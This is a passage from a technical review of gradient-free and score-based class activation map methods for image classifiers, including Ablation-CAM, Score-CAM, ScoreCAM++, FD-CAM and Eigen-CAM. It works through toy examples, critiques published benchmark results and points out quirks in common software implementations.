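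Grad-CAM's plain averaging of derivatives is another possible explanation. VGG-16 and AlexNet feed their feature maps into a fully connected layer with a separate weight for every grid position, so the derivative differs from cell to cell. Grad-CAM averages over all the cells of a channel, including those where the filter found nothing, while removing the channel changes only the active cells. The average can therefore misjudge a channel in these networks even when no unit has saturated. The results of Fu and colleagues give this explanation some support, since in their networks gradients weighted by activation came close to the true falls in score. A fair test of the saturation argument would need to compare Ablation-CAM with a gradient method that weights derivatives by activation.

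Grad-CAM still did better than Ablation-CAM on many individual images. Using 30 percent of the pixels, VGG-16 kept more of its confidence with Ablation-CAM's mask on 48.91 percent of images and with Grad-CAM's on 32.79 percent, and the rest were ties. On ResNet-50 the shares were 40.06 and 34.75 percent, and Average Increase slightly favored Grad-CAM, at 29.93 percent against 29.70. By these measures, the choice between the two methods seems to matter little for ResNet-50.

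The AlexNet figures are a reason for caution about the test itself. The drop should shrink as more of the image remains visible. It does on VGG-16, but on AlexNet it is 76.38 percent with a fifth of the pixels visible and 76.62 percent with half. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute the large drops to AlexNet's weaker ability to generalize. Alternatively, the blanked regions themselves may disturb AlexNet, and the score would then partly measure how a network reacts to damaged photographs. The comparison between methods may still be valid, since the photographs are damaged in the same way for both, but the size of the gap would be harder to interpret.

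### Subjective evaluations and single examples

Desai and Ramaswamy report that subjective evaluations also favored Ablation-CAM over Grad-CAM, and that its maps were class-discriminative in further experiments. However, a viewer's preference is weak evidence of faithfulness because it depends on what the viewer expects to see. If a network recognized bicycles partly by their riders, a faithful map for "bicycle" would also highlight the rider, and viewers would probably rate it lower.

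The supplement includes two more demonstrations, each based on a single example. In the first, a captioning network described a photograph as a dog running across a beach, and Desai and Ramaswamy drew separate maps for the words "dog" and "beach". This works because the method needs only a score that can be measured again after a channel is removed. In the second, they altered a picture of a boxer dog imperceptibly so that VGG-16's confidence in "boxer" fell from 42 percent to 0.02 percent, and Ablation-CAM still located the dog. They present this as robustness. It could also mean that the alteration mostly raised the scores of other classes and left the evidence for "boxer" in place, which a map built on the boxer logit would correctly reflect. However, a map that stays the same does not help explain why the confidence fell.

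### The saturation demonstration

To argue for removing channels, Desai and Ramaswamy rely on PASCAL VOC photographs in which Grad-CAM's map for one class extends onto an object of another. They attribute this to saturation of the output, and they take Grad-CAM's gradients after the sigmoid, where the saturation occurs.

Sigmoid saturation cannot explain why a heatmap spreads from one object to another. A saturated sigmoid shrinks every channel weight by the same factor, and rescaling the heatmap undoes this, although extreme saturation can blank the map. If the map for "person" spreads over the bottle when computed from the score after the sigmoid, it also does so when computed from the score before it. The spread must have some other cause, perhaps the hidden layers of VGG-16 or the averaging over silent cells. Ablation-CAM may well handle these photographs better, but they do not show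 that avoiding the sigmoid is the reason.

Differentiating the probability can still be justified, since it is the number a user sees. For softmax outputs, Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, also finds that it can give a more specific map. In a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Grad-CAM on the logit for "tiger cat" highlighted the dog as well, but Grad-CAM on the probability did not. Cai explains this by proving that, before the ReLU, the probability map for class c equals p_c · Σ_k p_k · (E_c − E_k), where the sum runs over the other classes and E is the map that Grad-CAM draws from a class's logit. The maps of competing classes are therefore subtracted from the target's. However, the whole probability map shrinks toward zero as p_c approaches 1. When ResNet-18 classified a photograph as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the probability map failed,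 while the logit map highlighted the animal.

That advantage does not extend to PASCAL VOC, where each class has its own sigmoid and the formula contains no subtraction. A better defence of the demonstration is that saturation also happens inside the head, where switching to the logit doesn't help. A hidden unit that has stopped responding can make the gradient zero for some channels but not others, as in the capped head y = min(m_1, 2) + m_2. Grad-CAM gives channel 1 a weight of zero. Removing channel 1 lowers the score from 3 to 1, so Ablation-CAM gives it a weight of 2/3 and channel 2 a weight of 1/3, and the top row reappears in the map.

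## Score-CAM: weighting a channel by using it to mask the image

Score-CAM fades out the parts of the image where a channel is inactive and weights the channel by the score the remaining parts get. Ablation-CAM instead removes the channel and measures how far the score falls. Wang and colleagues had used Score-CAM's masking procedure to look for false confidence in Grad-CAM before using it to set channel weights.

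### From feature map to weight

The calculation begins with an ordinary forward pass, which gives the feature maps of the target layer. Score-CAM enlarges each map A_k to the size of the image by interpolation. It then rescales the enlarged map, U_k, so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

H_k = (U_k − min U_k) / (max U_k − min U_k)

The result is a mask. Multiplying the image X by it, pixel by pixel, leaves the image untouched where the mask is 1, erases it where the mask is 0 and dims it in between. Wang and colleagues preferred this soft mask to a binary one because they were interested in regions, not single pixels. The network then scores the masked image, and subtracting the score of a baseline image X_b gives the channel's raw score:

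S_k = f(X · H_k) − f(X_b)

In Wang and colleagues' experiments the baseline consists of zeros. They first subtract the average ImageNet color from every pixel, so a zero stands for that average, and the mask fades the picture to a dull gray instead of black. After one such forward pass for every channel, a softmax across the channels turns the raw scores into weights,

α_k = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

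and the weights go into the common formula, L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k ).

Because the mask acts on the image and not on the feature maps, we also assume that each grid cell in the two-channel network responds only to its own quarter of the image, and that dimming this quarter dims the activations there by the same factor. Channel 1 has the feature map [8, 4; 0, 0], so its mask is [1, 0.5; 0, 0]. This mask keeps the 8, halves the 4 and removes channel 2's activation, so m_1 falls from 3 to 2.5 and m_2 falls from 1 to 0. The mask of channel 2 is [0, 0; 0, 1], which leaves m_2 at 1 and reduces m_1 to 0. The baseline score is zero.

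| | Linear head: y = m_1 + 5·m_2 | Capped head: y = min(m_1 + m_2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score of channel 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Raw score of channel 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Map with raw scores as weights | [20, 10; 0, 20] | [20, 10; 0, 4] |
| Map with softmax weights | [0.61, 0.30; 0, 3.70] | [6.54, 3.27; 0, 0.73] |

On the capped head, where Grad-CAM's map was blank, both versions give a sensible map that peaks at the upper left. On the linear head, both give the top row the wrong share. It supplies 3 of the 8 points, or 37.5 percent, but gets 60 percent of the map when the raw scores serve as weights, because the size of the activation counts twice, as it does in Ablation-CAM's map. With the softmax, the top row's share drops to 20 percent, because the exponential happens to shift the weights too far in the opposite direction.

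Score-CAM does better than removal when channels can replace each other. With A_2 = [0, 0; 0, 12] on the capped head, removing either channel left the score at 3, so both weights were zero. Masking gives raw scores of 2.5 and 3, so both regions appear in the map. In Shapley terms, removal measures what a channel contributes when it is added last, and masking measures roughly what its region contributes when it is added first. A single dog is enough for a high "dog" score, so a channel that covers only one of several dogs still gets weight. This may be why Wang and colleagues found that Score-CAM highlights several objects of the same class where Grad-CAM tends to highlight one.

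The opposite case is a class that the network recognizes only from a combination, such as two wheels together with a frame. An example is a head with y = min(m_1, m_2), which scores 1 on the original feature maps and 0 when either region is hidden. Both raw scores are therefore 0, and without the softmax the map is blank. Ablation-CAM handles this head well, giving each channel a weight of 1.

A more basic difference is that a channel's weight depends only on the region its feature map covers. Everything in that region stays visible after masking, and all the channels respond to it. Two channels with feature maps of the same shape therefore always get the same weight, even if one supports the class and the other counts against it. Suppose the network has a third channel with the map [6, 6; 0, 6], which the linear head ignores. Its mask uncovers everything that matters in the image, so its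 raw score is 8, compared with 2.5 and 5 for the two channels that the head uses. After the softmax, the third channel holds 95 percent of the weight, whereas CAM would give it zero.

### Random masks in RISE

The idea of weighting masks by the scores they produce came from earlier work. *RISE* proposed it for networks whose internal layers are out of reach. The method draws N small grids of random zeros and ones, enlarges them by interpolation, shifts each by a random number of pixels and multiplies the image by each in turn. If M_i is the i-th mask and E[M] the average value of a mask, the heatmap at pixel λ is

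S(λ) = 1/(N · E[M]) · Σ_i f(X · M_i) · M_i(λ)

With enough masks, this approaches the average score of those masked images in which pixel λ is visible.

Score-CAM uses the network's own channels as masks. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage because the feature maps already show where the network detected something, so the method doesn't have to generate masks separately. But the resulting saliency map no longer has a simple interpretation. Random masks cover every pixel about equally often, while many channels may be active in one part of the image and none in another. A location where many channels are active receives many contributions even if none of their scores is high.

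### What the softmax across channels does

In their published algorithm, Wang and colleagues explain the softmax only as a way to make the weights sum to 1. Dividing the weights by their total would do the same, and this scaling disappears anyway when software rescales the heatmap, so the softmax affects the result mainly through its exponential.

One is that the baseline drops out. Write f_k for the score of the image masked by channel k and b for the score of the baseline. Since exp(f_k − b) = exp(f_k) · exp(−b), the factor exp(−b) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and

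α_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

A gray baseline, a blurred one and no baseline at all therefore give identical maps. This removes a useful safeguard against misleading maps. If a network ignores the image and always returns the same score, every raw score is zero, and a map weighted by the raw scores is blank, as it should be. With the softmax, each of K channels gets the weight 1/K, and the map is the average of the feature maps, which may well outline an object. *RISE* would give a nearly flat map for such a network.

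The exponential is also always positive, so every channel gets a positive weight, even one whose masked image scores below the baseline. If the target layer ends in a ReLU, its activations are never negative, so the weighted sum isn't either. The final ReLU, which in Grad-CAM removes locations that support other classes, then has no effect.

The ratio of two weights is exp(f_i − f_j), so how much the weights differ depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose three masked images give the target class logits of 8, 7 and 2, and give a single rival class 5.8, 7 and 6.6. The target's probabilities are then 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01.

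If the scores are probabilities, the weights are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. The first region alone gives the class a probability near 1 and the third a probability near 0, yet their weights differ by a factor of only 2.4. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no two weights can differ by more than a factor of e, about 2.7. The ratio of the heat at any two places also stays within a factor of e of the ratio in a plain sum of the feature maps. For an unlikely class, where no mask raises the probability above 0.05, the weights agree to within about 5 percent, and the map is almost the same as a plain sum.

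Logits have no such limit. With them, the same three images get weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. In a layer with 512 channels, one channel whose logit is 6.3 higher than all the rest gets more weight than the other 511 combined. The weights also depend on the overall size of the logits. Doubling all the network's logits would not change how it ranks the classes for any image, but the weights would become 0.88, 0.12 and 0.000005.

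### Probability or logit?

The choice of score therefore decides whether Score-CAM averages nearly all channels or relies on a few, and Wang and colleagues describe it inconsistently. They define the network's output as a probability distribution and use the class probability in their formulas, but a comment in their algorithm calls the same quantity the logit. The algorithm applies a softmax across channels, but their formal definition of Score-CAM sets α_k equal to the raw score, with no softmax. Elsewhere they recommend "post-softmax" over "pre-softmax" values, which could mean the softmax across classes, which turns logits into probabilities, or the softmax across channels.

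Their reasons fit the softmax across classes better. They argue that each forward pass is independent and the size of its scores unpredictable, so a relative output is more meaningful than an absolute one. A probability is relative because it compares the target's logit with those of the other classes in the same pass. In their example photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for the cat also highlighted the dog when logits were used as weights, but post-softmax values separated the two animals. A probability would do this for the reason Cai gives for Grad-CAM, which is that it takes competing classes into account. A mask that uncovers the dog raises the dog's logit and so pushes the cat's probability toward zero, even if the cat's logit stays moderately high.

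The maps in the example also probably didn't come from probabilities with a softmax across channels, because the weights for the cat would then differ by less than a factor of e, too little for a clean separation. They most plausibly came from probabilities without that softmax, which matches the formal definition, although a softmax over logits could also sharpen a map. Here are the four possible ways to compute the weights for the three masked images, with a baseline score of zero and the weights rescaled to sum to 1.

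| Score | Softmax across channels | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | no | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| Probability | yes | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Logit | no | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Logit | yes | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.002 |

Widely available software follows the last row. The pytorch-grad-cam implementation of Wang and colleagues' method takes the target score from the network's raw output, which is a logit for an ordinary classifier, subtracts no baseline and applies a softmax across channels. The TorchCAM code (Fernandez, *Source code for torchcam.methods.activation*) does the same, except that it subtracts the logit of the unmasked image. This baseline is odd because it makes most raw scores negative, but the softmax cancels it, so the two libraries should agree closely on the weights.

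Other software computes the weights differently. The bug report *scorecam seems to be weighting all feature maps equally* (amirro1, 2024) quotes a line from a TensorFlow library that applies a softmax across classes to the predictions for each masked image. The user found that every weight came out as 1. The network probably had a single output, as binary classifiers often do, and the softmax of one number is always 1. Anyone comparing Score-CAM results from two sources should first check which recipe each used.

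### Two weaknesses of the masks

The rescaling step discards how strongly a channel responded. The feature maps [10, 0; 0, 0] and [0.1, 0; 0, 0] produce the same mask, although the second may be little more than noise. The second map still adds little to the final sum, which multiplies the weight by the original activations. A map such as [5.1, 5; 5, 5] is a bigger problem. The channel is almost equally active everywhere, but rescaling stretches the difference of 0.1 to full contrast, so the mask shows only the upper left. If the object is there, the channel gets a high weight and then adds about 5 times that weight to every cell, including the background.

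The formula is undefined for a flat channel because the denominator is zero. This includes channels that are zero everywhere for the image, which are common after a ReLU. An implementation has to skip flat channels or add a tiny number to the denominator. The copy of pytorch-grad-cam's file does neither, so one all-zero channel would probably make every weight invalid.

The other weakness is that masked images look unlike anything in the training data. A network trained on whole photographs has not learned to handle a patch of animal fading into uniform gray, and it may respond partly to the gray or to the outline of the patch. *RISE* describes this as spurious evidence. For example, a classifier may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Soft edges help, and Score-CAM's masks have them because interpolation smooths the coarse feature maps. However, dimming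 also lowers contrast, and unlike in the small example, the activations in a real network need not shrink in proportion. Subtracting the baseline was a reasonable attempt to remove the response to gray, but a half-gray image may not produce half the response of an all-gray one, and the softmax cancels the correction anyway. Ablation-CAM has a similar problem inside the network.

### ScoreCAM++: replacing the rescaling

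Singh (2024), in *Reliable or Deceptive?*, and later Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2025), in *ScoreCAM++*, present ScoreCAM++ as a simple modification of Score-CAM that changes how feature maps become masks. As Eshghi and colleagues summarize the argument, scaling to the range 0 to 1 can hide the difference between high-priority and low-priority activations. ScoreCAM++ instead passes the enlarged feature map through tanh, which leaves small values almost unchanged and brings large ones close to 1. For example, an activation of 0.1 becomes 0.10, 1 becomes 0.76, 2 becomes 0.96 and 4 becomes 0.999.

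This deals with the flat channels. The faint map [0.1, 0; 0, 0] now gives a faint mask that shows the top-left of the image at a tenth of its strength, and the map [5.1, 5; 5, 5] gives a mask close to 1 everywhere, which shows the whole image. However, ScoreCAM++ loses the differences among strong activations. Channel 1 of the small network, with activations of 8 and 4, gets the mask [1, 1; 0, 0] instead of [1, 0.5; 0, 0]. The masks also depend on the absolute size of the activations, which varies between networks and layers. If a layer's activations are all below 0.1, every masked image will be very dim.

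ScoreCAM++ also applies tanh to the feature maps in the final sum, so an activation of 80 adds about as much to the heatmap as an activation of 4. This reduces the double-counting of strong channels, but gives more influence to channels that cover a large area.

Eshghi and colleagues report that, on ImageNet with VGG-19, ScoreCAM++ had a much lower Average Drop and higher confidence than Score-CAM and the gradient methods. They conclude that normalization and gating can substantially affect faithfulness even within one family of methods. The result deserves some caution because tanh tends to brighten heatmaps over a larger area, which is an advantage on Average Drop unless every method reveals the same amount of the image.

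### FD-CAM: grouping channels and bringing gradients back

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FD-CAM*, consider Score-CAM more faithful than Grad-CAM when an image contains several targets, but worse at telling classes apart. They argue that if the network gives a class a low score, masking changes that score very little, so the weights carry little information about the class. In their example, VGG-16 gives "dog" a score of 97.12 percent and "cat" 0.68 percent for the same picture.

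FD-CAM switches channels off instead of masking the image. For each channel, it selects the 5 percent of channels in the layer whose feature maps are most similar to that channel's, measured by cosine similarity. It records how much the score falls when this group is switched off, as Ablation-CAM does for a single channel, and the score when only this group is left on. The channel's score s_k is the average of the two numbers.

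This design addresses both failures described for the small networks. If channels can replace each other, switching off the group also removes the substitutes, provided their feature maps are similar. If a class depends on a combination of features, switching off the group lowers the class score, even though the group alone would not raise it.

Li and colleagues then combine s_k with the Grad-CAM weight. After rescaling both to the range 0 to 1, which the hats indicate, the channel weight is

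ω_k = α̂_k · exp(ŝ_k) − 0.5

The gradient largely determines the weights in this formula, since the exponential can multiply a weight by at most e. FD-CAM is therefore a hybrid and not a gradient-free method. Subtracting 0.5 allows weights to be negative.

The Score-CAM paper tests the method on VGG-16 with 2,000 ImageNet images, removing (deletion) or adding (insertion) 3.6 percent of the image at each step. Higher scores are better for insertion and for the difference between insertion and deletion, and lower scores are better for deletion.

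| | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM | FD-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.5357 | 0.5422 | 0.5502 | 0.5534 |
| Deletion | 0.1117 | 0.1059 | 0.1013 | 0.1001 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.4240 | 0.4363 | 0.4489 | 0.4533 |

FD-CAM scores best on insertion and on the difference, but its lead over Ablation-CAM is very small, and Group-CAM, another score-based method, did better on deletion with 0.0921. The tests of individual components are more informative. Without grouping or the switch-on experiment, the difference was 0.4176. Grouping raised it to 0.4376, and adding the switch-on experiment raised it to 0.4533. Leaving out the subtraction of 0.5 lowered it to 0.4393, so allowing negative weights contributed almost as much as the switch-on experiment. This suggests that Score-CAM performs worse because its softmax makes every weight positive, although the test concerns a different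 formula.

To measure how well the maps separate classes, Li and colleagues used the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, which counts a hit when a map's highest value falls inside a box around an object of the target class. Score-CAM hit 78.46 percent of the time, Grad-CAM 81.20 percent and FD-CAM 83.70 percent. This ranking is consistent with their criticism of Score-CAM, but Score-CAM trails Grad-CAM by less than three percentage points.

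### Wang and colleagues' tests on VGG-16

Score-CAM did much better in its own paper's evaluation. Wang and colleagues used 2,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set for the first four scores below, and 500 for the last.

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 47.8% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | 19.6% | 18.9% | 30.6% |
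| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.386 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Energy inside the object's box (higher is better) | 48.1% | 49.3% | 63.7% |

Score-CAM does best on every line, and by a large margin on Average Drop. For that test, Wang and colleagues multiplied the image by the heatmap after muting half of the pixels. The heatmap's values apparently still dimmed the other half, so a map with a broad plateau would leave more of the image visible than one with a narrow peak.

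Average Drop resembles the way Score-CAM computes its weights. Score-CAM gives more weight to channels that produce a high score when they mask the image, and Average Drop measures how well a heatmap preserves the score when it masks the image. Grad-CAM's weights have no such similarity to the test. The similarity does not make the result wrong, since a faithful map should pass the test too, but Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM is smaller on tests that remove or restore pixels outright. Its Average Drop is about a third lower than Grad-CAM's, while its deletion score is 13 percent lower and its insertion score is 8 percent higher.

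The energy score is the share of a map's heat that falls inside a box around the object. Wang and colleagues used only images with a single box for the target class, and left out those in which the object fills more than half of the picture, because almost any map would do well on them. The score measures agreement with a human annotation, so it is weak evidence of what the network used. For example, Mask, a method that learns a mask by optimization, had the second-highest energy score in the comparison, 56.1 percent, but the worst Average Drop, 63.5 percent. RISE scored 36.3 percent for energy, 47.0 percent for Average Drop and 14.0 percent for Average Increase, so by these measures the network's own feature maps made better masks than random grids did.

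Wang and colleagues also suggest using the maps to find faults in a model. In one example, the network classified a photograph labelled "bicycle" as "person". They compared the maps for the two classes and concluded that the network had linked the classes because most bicycle images in the training set include people. The maps can show that the person in the photograph led the network to the wrong answer. The training-set explanation is plausible, but testing it would require counting how many of the bicycle training images include people.

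Later independent tests by Li and colleagues provide a partial check on the VGG-16 results, because they used the same architecture and the same number of images. Score-CAM again beat Grad-CAM on both insertion and deletion, but by smaller margins. Its lead was 0.0065 on insertion, compared with 0.029 in the original tests, and 0.0058 on deletion, compared with 0.012. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because the step sizes differ and the starting images may differ as well.

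## Eigen-CAM: taking the first principal component of the activations

Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM both run the classifier head once per channel to set that channel's weight, but Eigen-CAM doesn't use the head. Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, compute the heatmap from the target layer's activations alone, using the combination of channels that keeps as much of the activation as possible. They argue that gradients are noisy, and that methods which send a score back through the network work only when the classification is correct. The convolutional layers may have detected the right features even if the fully connected layers then misclassify the image.

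Eigen-CAM has become popular. In *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, Omae and Takahashi (2025) counted 545 citations for it in July 2025, compared with 590 for Ablation-CAM. They note that Eigen-CAM has been applied to medical images and power grid faults.

### One matrix and its singular vectors

Eigen-CAM first arranges the activations in a matrix O, with one row per grid location and one column per channel. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes this step as merging the two spatial dimensions into one. A layer with 512 channels and a 14 by 14 grid gives a matrix of 196 rows and 512 columns. Each column is one feature map written out as a list.

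Muhammad and Yeasin write the activations O as the image multiplied by a matrix that combines the weights of all layers up to the target layer. This is shorthand, because with ReLUs and pooling between the layers, no single matrix works for every image. In practice, the activations are computed in one forward pass.

Singular value decomposition then factors the matrix into three others:

O = U Σ V^T

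Each column of V, called a right singular vector, contains one number per channel. Each column of U contains one number per location, so it can be displayed as an image. Σ has the singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on along its diagonal, from largest to smallest, and zeros elsewhere. The product UΣV^T equals the sum σ_1·u_1·v_1^T + σ_2·u_2·v_2^T + …, where u_i and v_i are the i-th columns of U and V. In the i-th matrix of this sum, every channel has the same spatial pattern u_i, scaled by that channel's entry in v_i. Of all matrices built from a single pattern, the first is the closest to O in squared error.

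Eigen-CAM projects the activations on the first right singular vector:

L = O · v_1

Multiplying O by v_1 sums the feature maps, weighted by the entries of v_1. This is the common formula with α_k equal to the k-th entry of v_1 and no ReLU. The product equals σ_1·u_1, the dominant spatial pattern.

The first right singular vector, v_1, is the list of channel weights, with squares summing to 1, that makes the sum of the squared cells in the map as large as possible. For any weights v, this sum equals v^T(O^T O)v, so v_1 is the eigenvector of O^T O with the largest eigenvalue. O^T O is a square matrix with a row and a column for each channel. Its diagonal holds each channel's total squared activation, and its other entries are large when two channels are strongly active in the same places.

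For the two-channel network, with A_1 = [8, 4; 0, 0] and A_2 = [0, 0; 0, 4], the rows of O are (8, 0), (4, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 4). Channel 1 has a total squared activation of 64 + 16 = 80 and channel 2 has 16. The channels are never active in the same cell, so the other entries are zero and O^T O = diag(80, 16). The first singular vector is (1, 0), and the map is

L = [8, 4; 0, 0]

This map accounts for 80 of the 96 units of squared activation, or 83 percent. It is the same for both heads because the calculation uses neither. The map is reasonable for the capped head, since channel 1 has a Shapley value of 2.5 out of 3. For the linear head, it leaves out the region that contributes 5 of the 8 points.

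### Centring and the arbitrary sign

Principal component analysis, from which Eigen-CAM takes its name, normally subtracts each column's mean before the decomposition, so that the components describe variation around the average. The formula of Muhammad and Yeasin has no such step, and it makes a difference. The channel means in the example are 3 and 1, and subtracting them turns the rows into (5, −1), (1, −1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 3). The table O^T O becomes

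[44, −12; −12, 12]

with eigenvalues 48 and 8. The first eigenvector is proportional to (3, −1), and the map is proportional to

[16, 4; −8, −12]

Channel 2 now has a negative weight because it is active where channel 1 is not. The lower-left cell, where neither channel responded, is less negative than the lower-right cell, where channel 2 responded. Setting the negative cells to zero leaves [16, 4; 0, 0], which is similar to the uncentred map but has a sharper peak.

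If v_1 maximizes the sum of squares, so does −v_1, and a numerical routine may return either one. This ambiguity is easy to resolve if the activations are not centred and the target layer ends in a ReLU. All the activations are then non-negative, and so are all the entries of O^T O. Replacing any negative entries of v_1 with their absolute values therefore cannot reduce v^T(O^T O)v, so some maximizing vector has no negative entries. That vector gives a map that is non-negative everywhere. If the routine returns the opposite vector, the map is non-positive everywhere, and flipping its sign corrects it.

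Centring removes this guarantee. Each centred column sums to zero, so the map does too, and it must contain both positive and negative cells unless it is zero everywhere. If the routine returns the opposite sign in the example, the map is proportional to [−16, −4; 8, 12]. Setting the negative cells to zero gives [0, 0; 8, 12]. The true peak disappears, and the heatmap is brightest in the lower-right cell, where there was no activation.

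Widely used software appears to centre the activations first. The pytorch-grad-cam class copied in Hugging Face's *AURA_CXR / pytorch_grad_cam /eigen_cam.py* passes the activations to a shared projection routine. The version of this routine in AiTLAS, whose visualization code is based on pytorch-grad-cam, subtracts each channel's mean, decomposes the result, projects it onto the first right singular vector and sets negative cells to zero. According to a comment in the code, centring "seems to be important here" because the image otherwise comes out negative.

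The comment makes sense because, without centring, the routine apparently returned the all-negative version of the map, which would become blank once the negative cells were set to zero. Centring guarantees some positive cells, so the user always sees a heatmap, but the code doesn't ensure that the right cells are positive. Changing the sign of the uncentred map would have fixed the problem without changing the method.

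Chung and Ying (2025), in *Seg-Eigen-CAM*, also warn that the arbitrary sign can make Eigen-CAM unstable, especially in scenes with several classes. Their method is for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. It multiplies the activations by gradients, cell by cell, before the decomposition, so unlike Eigen-CAM it is not gradient-free. It then corrects the sign.

Bro's *Sign correction in SVD and PCA* provides code for a more general rule, which chooses the direction in which most of the data vectors point, judged by their inner products with the singular vector. On centred data these inner products always sum to zero, so their sum cannot determine the direction. Squaring each one and keeping its sign before adding them works better. In the example this gives 256 + 16 − 64 − 144 = 64, which is positive, so the rule selects the map with its peak at the upper left.

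### Strong activations and important ones

Eigen-CAM depends on Muhammad and Yeasin's assumption that training preserves the relevant spatial features through the layers and smooths out the irrelevant ones. If so, whatever dominates the last convolutional layer should be what the network uses. This is plausible for a photograph with one large object, because responding strongly to anything else would do little to help classification. But the calculation does not test this assumption, which can fail in several ways.

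A large, uniform background can dominate the map because it covers so many cells. Suppose that in a grid of 196 cells, a "grass" channel has an activation of 3 in 180 cells and a "dog" channel has an activation of 10 in the other 16. The squared activations total 1,620 for the grass and 1,600 for the dog. The uncentred map therefore shows only the grass, although the dog's activations are more than three times as strong.

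Centring helps here because subtracting the mean from a channel that is equally active everywhere sets it to zero. In the example, the first component of the centred activations separates the dog from the grass by giving them opposite signs. The map shows the dog if the sign comes out right, and otherwise shows the grass.

A few very strong channels can also dominate, because activations count by their squares. A channel with activations ten times larger than another's counts a hundred times as much. But the scale of a channel's activations is partly arbitrary, so two networks that give the same output for every image can get different Eigen-CAM maps. Suppose we multiply all of channel 2's activations by 3, so that its map becomes [0, 0; 0, 12], and divide its weight in the linear head by 3. The score is still 8, the network's output is unchanged for every other image, and Grad-CAM's map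 is still [2, 1; 0, 5]. But O^T O is now diag(80, 144), so Eigen-CAM's map moves from the top row to the lower right.

The map can jump when two patterns are nearly equal in strength. If the active cell of channel 2 has the value 8.9, its squared activation is 79.2, just below channel 1's 80, and the map is [8, 4; 0, 0]. At 9, the squared activation is 81 and the map is [0, 0; 0, 9]. The change would be more gradual if the channels were active in the same places, but a picture with two separate objects that activate the network about equally strongly comes close to this example.

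### The ImageNet localization test

Muhammad and Yeasin evaluated Eigen-CAM with the same kind of box test that Selvaraju and colleagues had used to check the ReLU. They kept the cells above a threshold and drew the box around the largest connected region. The table gives error rates in percent on the ImageNet validation set, so lower is better.

| Network | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
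| AlexNet | 53.02 | 71.16 | 67.19 |
| VGG-16 | 47.67 | 56.51 | 57.20 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.28 | 74.26 | 60.09 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.07 | 75.29 | 55.37 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.26 | 64.84 | 48.34 |

Eigen-CAM beats Grad-CAM on all five networks and loses to CAM only on ResNet-101. Muhammad and Yeasin report improvements over the best competing method of 12 points on AlexNet, 7.5 on VGG-16, 11 on GoogLeNet and 2.7 on DenseNet. The DenseNet figure conflicts with their table, which shows a lead over CAM of 0.3 points.

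The comparison is uneven. According to the Eigen-CAM paper, the earlier methods were evaluated only on correct predictions, while Eigen-CAM was evaluated on all 50,000 images. It is unclear which side this favors. If the figures for the earlier methods leave out the misclassified images, those methods had an easier test, since objects that a network recognizes are probably also easier to locate. In that case, the comparison understates Eigen-CAM's lead.

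But the usual benchmark rule, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, accepts a prediction only if both the class and the box are right. Under this rule, every misclassified image counts as a failure for the other methods, while Eigen-CAM needs only a correct box. VGG misclassified 31.2 percent of images in the tests of Zhou and colleagues. If Grad-CAM's error of 56.51 percent includes a similar share, its boxes were wrong in only about 37 percent of the images that the network classified correctly. That would be better than Eigen-CAM's 47.67 percent, although Eigen-CAM's figure also covers the harder images that the network misclassified. Which method did better on VGG-16 therefore depends on whether Grad-CAM's figure counts misclassified images as errors.

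Muhammad and Yeasin also copied the figures for every competing method except Grad-CAM from an earlier paper on CNN Fixations, which traces strong activations back from the class score to the image. They set their own threshold between 5 and 15 percent of the maximum, depending on the network. A lower threshold gives a larger box, so the choice can affect the error considerably. Choosing the best value on the test images would make the method look more accurate than it is.

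Like ResNet-50, ResNet-101 has the ending for which CAM and Grad-CAM are equivalent apart from the ReLU, yet their errors on ResNet-101 differ by 16.5 points. Differences in thresholds, code or target layer could account for this gap, which is larger than Eigen-CAM's 9.6-point lead over Grad-CAM on the same network. The table is good evidence that the dominant pattern in the activations often coincides with the labelled object, but weak evidence that Eigen-CAM locates the object better than the other methods do.

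### KPCA-CAM: a kernel in place of the plain product

A later comparison in *KPCA-CAM* (Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues, 2024) reversed the ranking. It used 5,000 random images from the same validation set and a threshold of 15 percent for every method. A predicted box counted as correct if it and the true box shared at least half of their combined area. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better.

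| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.94 | 69.54 | 61.49 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 63.96 | 70.71 | 60.96 |
| Eigen-CAM | 28.32 | 55.08 | 39.80 |
| KPCA-CAM, sigmoid kernel | 72.46 | 72.35 | 69.27 |
| KPCA-CAM, RBF kernel | 63.48 | 63.95 | 58.13 |

These figures cover only images the network classified correctly. Every score fell slightly when images with the right class among the top five predictions were also accepted, which can happen only if misclassified images are left out of the total. All the methods were therefore tested on the same images, and Eigen-CAM came last on every network.

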